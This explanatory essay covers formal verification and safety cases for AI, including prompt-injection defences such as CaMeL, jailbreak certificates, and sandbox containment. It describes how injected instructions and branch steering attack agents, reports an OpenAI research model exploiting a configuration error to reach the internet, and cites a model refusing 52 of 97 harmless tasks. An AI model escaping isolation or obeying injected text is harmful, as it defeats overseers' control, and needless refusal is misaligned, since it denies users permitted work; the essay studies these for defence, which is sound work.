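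A gatekeeper only restrains an AI that runs behind it. If people can download a dangerous model, some will run it without a gatekeeper, so it becomes more urgent to protect the systems that the model might attack. None of the reasons for the change of course is about whether anyone can build a sound world model, so the change doesn't refute the original proposal. But the programme will now produce less evidence for the proposal, because there will be fewer demonstrations on physical systems. Some earlier projects are continuing, including one that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

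Cybersecurity is an easier test of the approach because the world that software operates in is much simpler to model than a power grid. Verified software on the HACMS helicopter had already withstood professional attackers. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power, water and air traffic control systems, which now send data over the internet that once travelled on dedicated wires. A proof could show that the firewall enforces its rules on every message, but not that the rules are right or that no attacker has stolen an engineer's password.

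ARIA seems well aware of this gap. Its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects had one track for teams that build and verify components and another for adversarial evaluation. In its new thesis, ARIA expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and assumptions as proof scales up, so it plans tools that help people find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The thesis also includes monitoring during operation. The programme's view of where the remaining risk lies is now quite close to Hatfield-Dodds's.

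In one of his objections, Dickson asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. In her 2025 reply, Ammann proposed cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. A year later, her thesis also lists the problem among the challenges that need further work, because a regulator who didn't produce a proof still needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system under review.

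### When AI writes the proofs

Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems, but much less with modelling and specification. The first part of that forecast has come true. In early 2025, Ammann reported that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had already risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

Guaranteed Safe AI seminars' *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* describes tests from 2025 in which a language model had to write a program from a specification and prove it correct. It succeeded in 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, three systems for machine-checked proof. Models have improved considerably since then. Syme's *Lean Squad* (April 2026) reported that AI agents had written specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems about three real codebases with almost no human labour. The agents also found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

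Such agents remove the labour of writing proofs, which used to be the main practical obstacle to verified software. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small checker rejects any invalid step.

No checker can reject a specification for not matching what people meant. Suppose a drone's software limits its altitude to 120 feet, although the programmer meant 120 metres. An AI that infers the specification from the code will write "the drone never exceeds 120 feet" and prove it. The proof is valid, but the specification now contains the programmer's mistake. The autopilot bugs show that writing specifications can expose errors, but only if someone compares the code with an independent idea of what it should do.

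The effort saved by automating proof depends on how much of the work is proof. The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel and 11 proving it correct, so an AI that did the whole proof would cut the total from 13 person-years to two. For a power grid, the proportions might be reversed, with two person-years of proof and 11 of modelling, measuring and checking assumptions. The same AI would then cut the total only to 11.

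Reviewing can also become the bottleneck. If a person needed ten minutes per theorem to check that it states something useful, reviewing 1,200 theorems would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. Reviewers can save time by checking only the main theorems and the definitions they depend on, but those are usually the hardest to judge.

AI can help with modelling too. Ammann expects it to suggest changes to a model, find contradictions and derive surprising consequences that reveal a missing assumption. She doesn't want it to do all the modelling, because a mistaken or scheming AI could leave out the behaviour that makes a plan dangerous. Her new thesis adds that the benefit depends on how reliable and aligned the AI is, which remains uncertain.

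*July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) warns that venture capital investment in formal methods doesn't improve AI security by default. Some companies that build AI provers plan to sell tools for checking software, while at least one only wants to solve mathematical problems.

Proofs that take little effort to produce can still help engineers choose better premises. The tank's engineers could ask an AI to redo the proof for disturbances of 2, 3, 4 and 5 degrees, and see how much performance they would lose with each extra degree. This is trivial for the tank, where the proof is a simple sum, but for a grid with thousands of components it could once have taken years. The engineers would then know how large a disturbance they can allow for without losing too much performance. To find out how large a disturbance they need to allow for, they still have to study the tank's records,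 inspect the valves and ask the people who operate it.

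## Frontier language models: where formal evidence enters a safety case

Ammann's doubts about guarantees for chatbots concern language, but chatbots' uses are just as open-ended. SMIRK's developers could restrict their braking system to country roads in daylight. Frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose models available, have no such natural operating domain. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expect that these models will usually be deployed widely, with many people using them in open-ended ways. In their example, anyone with a free online account has access.

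A developer could define the verified domain D as every text up to the model's maximum length. That would cover whatever users type, but not the effects of the model's replies. Gopinath (2026) notes in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that a reply that is harmless as advice can have serious consequences when it directly starts a payment or changes a database. Customers choose which tools to connect to the model, so the developer often doesn't know what a given reply will cause.

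Writing the specification is even harder. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definition of "systemic" risk from the EU's AI Act and a California law on frontier AI. A court can apply such definitions, but formal verification requires a formula that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and the output alone often doesn't determine which it is. For example, a list of weak points in a company's network is useful to both its engineers and attackers.

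### Safety cases for frontier models and their critics

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the measures around it would prevent one, that it would behave well even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a case of the first kind. Their example of an unacceptable risk is a chance of 10⁻⁷ or more per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the 3/n rule, showing from experience alone that a model stays below this limit would take 30 million years without such an event. The evidence in the sketch is therefore indirect. Experts agree on capabilities that the model must not have, testers inside and outside the company look for them, and forecasters estimate how much the model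 might improve after release through better prompts and software. None of this evidence is formal, and it is hard to see how it could support a figure as low as 10⁻⁷.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this literature from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. They mainly object that it concentrates on the decision to deploy, when a developer tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and concludes that it is safe. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers make throughout development, and tests are only one step. They also find gaps in the arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. If developers borrow the name "safety case" without the methods, the record of safety cases in other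 industries gives no reason to trust theirs.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects instead that safety cases make people reason worse, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risks from the start of development.

The comparison with aircraft engines is only partly fair. Nobody designs a language model's weights the way engineers design a turbine blade, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests than it would for an engine. However, people do design the software around the model, and the most useful formal results so far are about that software.

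### What OpenAI relies on

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Under the guidelines, several senior managers review the argument and each can veto the run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The guidelines apply during training and not just before release, which addresses part of the criticism by Feakins and colleagues.

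In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next. The table draws on a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Main safeguards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation, monitoring | Teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out; monitors check all activity |
| Use by staff | Alignment, misuse classifiers, monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can read the model; replays of past coding sessions |
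| Public release | Alignment, misuse classifiers, later investigation | Further tests, including by outsiders; a review of alerts from staff use |

Everything in the last column is a test or an observation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. OpenAI can also no longer argue that its models are too weak at cybersecurity to cause serious harm. According to EconoTimes, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both have OpenAI's highest rating in that field, "Critical".

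### CaMeL: limiting what untrusted text can do

A language model that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Training a model to ignore such instructions helps but does not guarantee that it will. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead changes the software around the model.

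Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants in a database. CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program: read the database, summarise the result, send the summary to Julie.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, does the summarising. It is the only model that reads the applicants' data.
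3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against security policies before every tool call.

If an applicant's entry contains an instruction to email all the data to a stranger, the instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't send email, and the program contains no step that sends the data to a stranger.

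In the opening section's terms, the domain D is every text the tools could return, regardless of length or content. D can be far larger than the domain of any image certificate because, as in a simplex design, the argument holds whatever the untrusted component does. It depends on the interpreter working correctly and on the request and tool descriptions being trustworthy.

The original CaMeL design came without a machine-checked proof. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLoT* that its developers listed the lack of formality as a limitation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supplies a theorem for agents written in a small formal language, including one that follows the CaMeL pattern. Under this theorem, changing data labelled "untrusted" can't affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. The Python interpreter that runs a real agent would need its own proof.

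A safety case could therefore claim that, whatever the tools return, this agent only makes tool calls that its plan allows, and that the plan comes only from the user's request and other trusted information. It could not claim that the agent does no harm, because the user may want something harmful, the privileged model may write a bad plan, or an injected falsehood may end up in the summary that Julie receives. The policies can stop some misuse of data, for example by blocking messages that would send private information to people who aren't allowed to read it, but somebody has to write a policy for each such harm.

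### Plans with many branches

The guarantee weakens as plans become more flexible. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for everything that might appear there. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simpler office tasks. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of unprotected frontier models.

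An attacker still can't add a step to such a plan, but may be able to influence which branch the agent takes by disguising what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies help less here because the same click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the cursor. At the extreme, a plan with a branch for every possible action would satisfy the specification without ruling out any action.

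CaMeLoT adds a check of the plan. Before the agent acts, it turns the program into a finite set of states and runs a model checker, a tool that explores every path through them. If some path breaks a rule, such as a security team's rule that nobody may cut a computer off from the network without approval, the model checker returns that path, and the privileged model can revise the plan. The check treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it rejects some safe plans.

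In a safety case, this check could support the claim that approval comes before disconnection on every path through the plan, but not that the approver had accurate information or that disconnecting the computer was a good idea.

### Several protected agents

In many products, one agent now assigns tasks to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's guarantee does not hold in this setup. When one agent includes a summary in an instruction to another, the second agent treats the whole message as a trusted request from its user. Text that the first agent had correctly marked as untrusted then shapes the second agent's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this flaw if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

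The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 test cases for each model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
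| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 scores zero both with multi-CaMeL and without any protection, but the two results support different claims. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the unprotected result may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since in the study they cite, large-scale testing with attacks that adapt to the target broke every frontier model. The protected result is also supported by an argument that covers attacks nobody has tried, though only those that would change the plan.

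The protection makes the agents less useful. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the losses may shrink as models improve.

A system can also satisfy a safety property simply by refusing too many tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the attack benchmark, even though these runs contained no attack. Gopinath points out that a system that refuses everything satisfies any rule about what it must not do. He therefore wants specifications to also list behaviours that the system must be able to produce.

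### Certificates for small changes to a prompt

The next group of guarantees concerns how a model, or a filter in front of it, handles a prompt. Adding certain strings of apparent nonsense to a prompt can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence called erase-and-check, whose guarantee has a very short proof.

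Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defence runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 versions, the system rejects the prompt. One of the versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, no addition of up to 20 tokens can get it through. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the 21 filter runs cover about 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions.

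The defence needs far more computation if the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere in the prompt, because it then has to check every combination of deletions. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to three insertions, there are 166,751 versions to check. False alarms also become more likely, because an innocent prompt has to pass the filter in every version. If the false alarm rate were one in a thousand per version and the errors were independent, checking 21 versions would reject about 2% of innocent prompts, and checking 166,751 would reject practically all of them.

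A safety case could claim that if the filter flags a harmful request on a given list, it will still flag that request with up to 20 tokens added at the end. It doesn't follow that nobody can get harmful help from the model, because a rewording can change nearly every token and keep the meaning, much as a small rotation moves a photograph far outside its certified ball. The certificate also depends on which requests the filter flags in the first place, since the theorem doesn't apply to a request that the filter misses in its plain form.

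### Proofs about very small transformers

Proofs about the weights themselves exist only for tiny models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to pick the largest number in a short list. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and running the network on all of them is a complete proof of its accuracy.

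Checking every possible input is infeasible for a large model. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs based on how a network works, using small networks that find the largest number in a list. Roughly, such a network gives the most attention weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof that bounds how far the weights depart from this description can cover many lists at once. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave better bounds.

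The main obstacle was that each part of the network departs slightly from the neat description, with no apparent pattern. In practice these errors mostly cancel out, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. That worst-case total grows with every part, and a model with billions of weights has a great many parts.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof was three times faster than trying every input, and established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. This is progress on explaining a network, but there are only 14,400 possible inputs, so testing all of them was already practical.

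A safety case could use such a result to claim that this network gives the right answer on at least a stated share of all possible lists. It could not make a similar claim about a chatbot's advice, because nobody has a formula for the right answer. A guarantee about a share of inputs is also weak against an attacker, who needs only one input that produces a wrong answer. A guarantee covering 99.9% of lists would still leave nearly 17,000 on which the network may be wrong.

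### When someone searches for the gaps

The inequality in the opening section depends on q, the chance that a system leaves the conditions of the proof in a given hour. For a car, the estimate of q comes from records of weather and traffic. Unlike the weather, an attacker deliberately looks for situations that the engineers left out.

Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model do something harmful. A test of 949 random prompts would almost certainly miss the problem, and an ordinary user might never see it. But an attacker who can submit a million random prompts has a 63% chance of finding a harmful one, and a methodical search would need fewer. The attacker can then reuse that prompt, which raises the chance of failure on each attempt from one in a million to nearly one. The bound w·p for changed driving conditions gives no useful limit here, because w, the factor by which a situation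 becomes more common, could be a million.

Coverage claims have the same weakness. Suppose 90% of past attacks added a short string to the end of a prompt, and a certificate now rules those out. If attackers carry on as before, successful attacks fall by 90%. If most of them can easily switch to another method, successful attacks may hardly fall. The 90% figure accurately described past attacks, but it depended on which methods worked at the time, and the certificate has changed which methods work.

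As with image certificates, an attacker gains nothing by searching the verified domain for an input that violates the proven property. A proof is therefore more valuable against an adversary than against chance failures. But attacks will concentrate on the proof's premises and on whatever the specification leaves out. The proof's value then depends on how hard those are to exploit, and past failure rates are little help in estimating that.

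Even without an outside attacker, a capable model can exploit weaknesses in the remainder if it looks for ways to complete a task that its developers didn't foresee. On September 20, 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access during training. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop, so a safety case has to add detection time to that figure.

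The combined reliability of several layers of protection is also harder to estimate. OpenAI surrounds its research models with restricted permissions, virtual machines and a network boundary. As with separate perception systems in a car, the layers' failure rates can't simply be multiplied. A model that gets through the first layer may then look for a gap in the second, and the same skill may help it with both.

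The most relevant evidence comes from tests that also search for ways to escape. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolation, which is more informative than counting past escapes. The result applies to models about as capable as those in the test, with about as much time and computing power. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that includes such a limit. It allows for one year of expected improvement in prompts and surrounding software, and for further training with about 10% of the original computing power. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new safety case.

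A proof that the isolation software keeps programs apart would hold for any program running inside it, however capable. The seL4 kernel already has a proof of this kind. But that proof assumes the hardware works correctly, and a more capable model might find a hardware flaw that human testers had missed.
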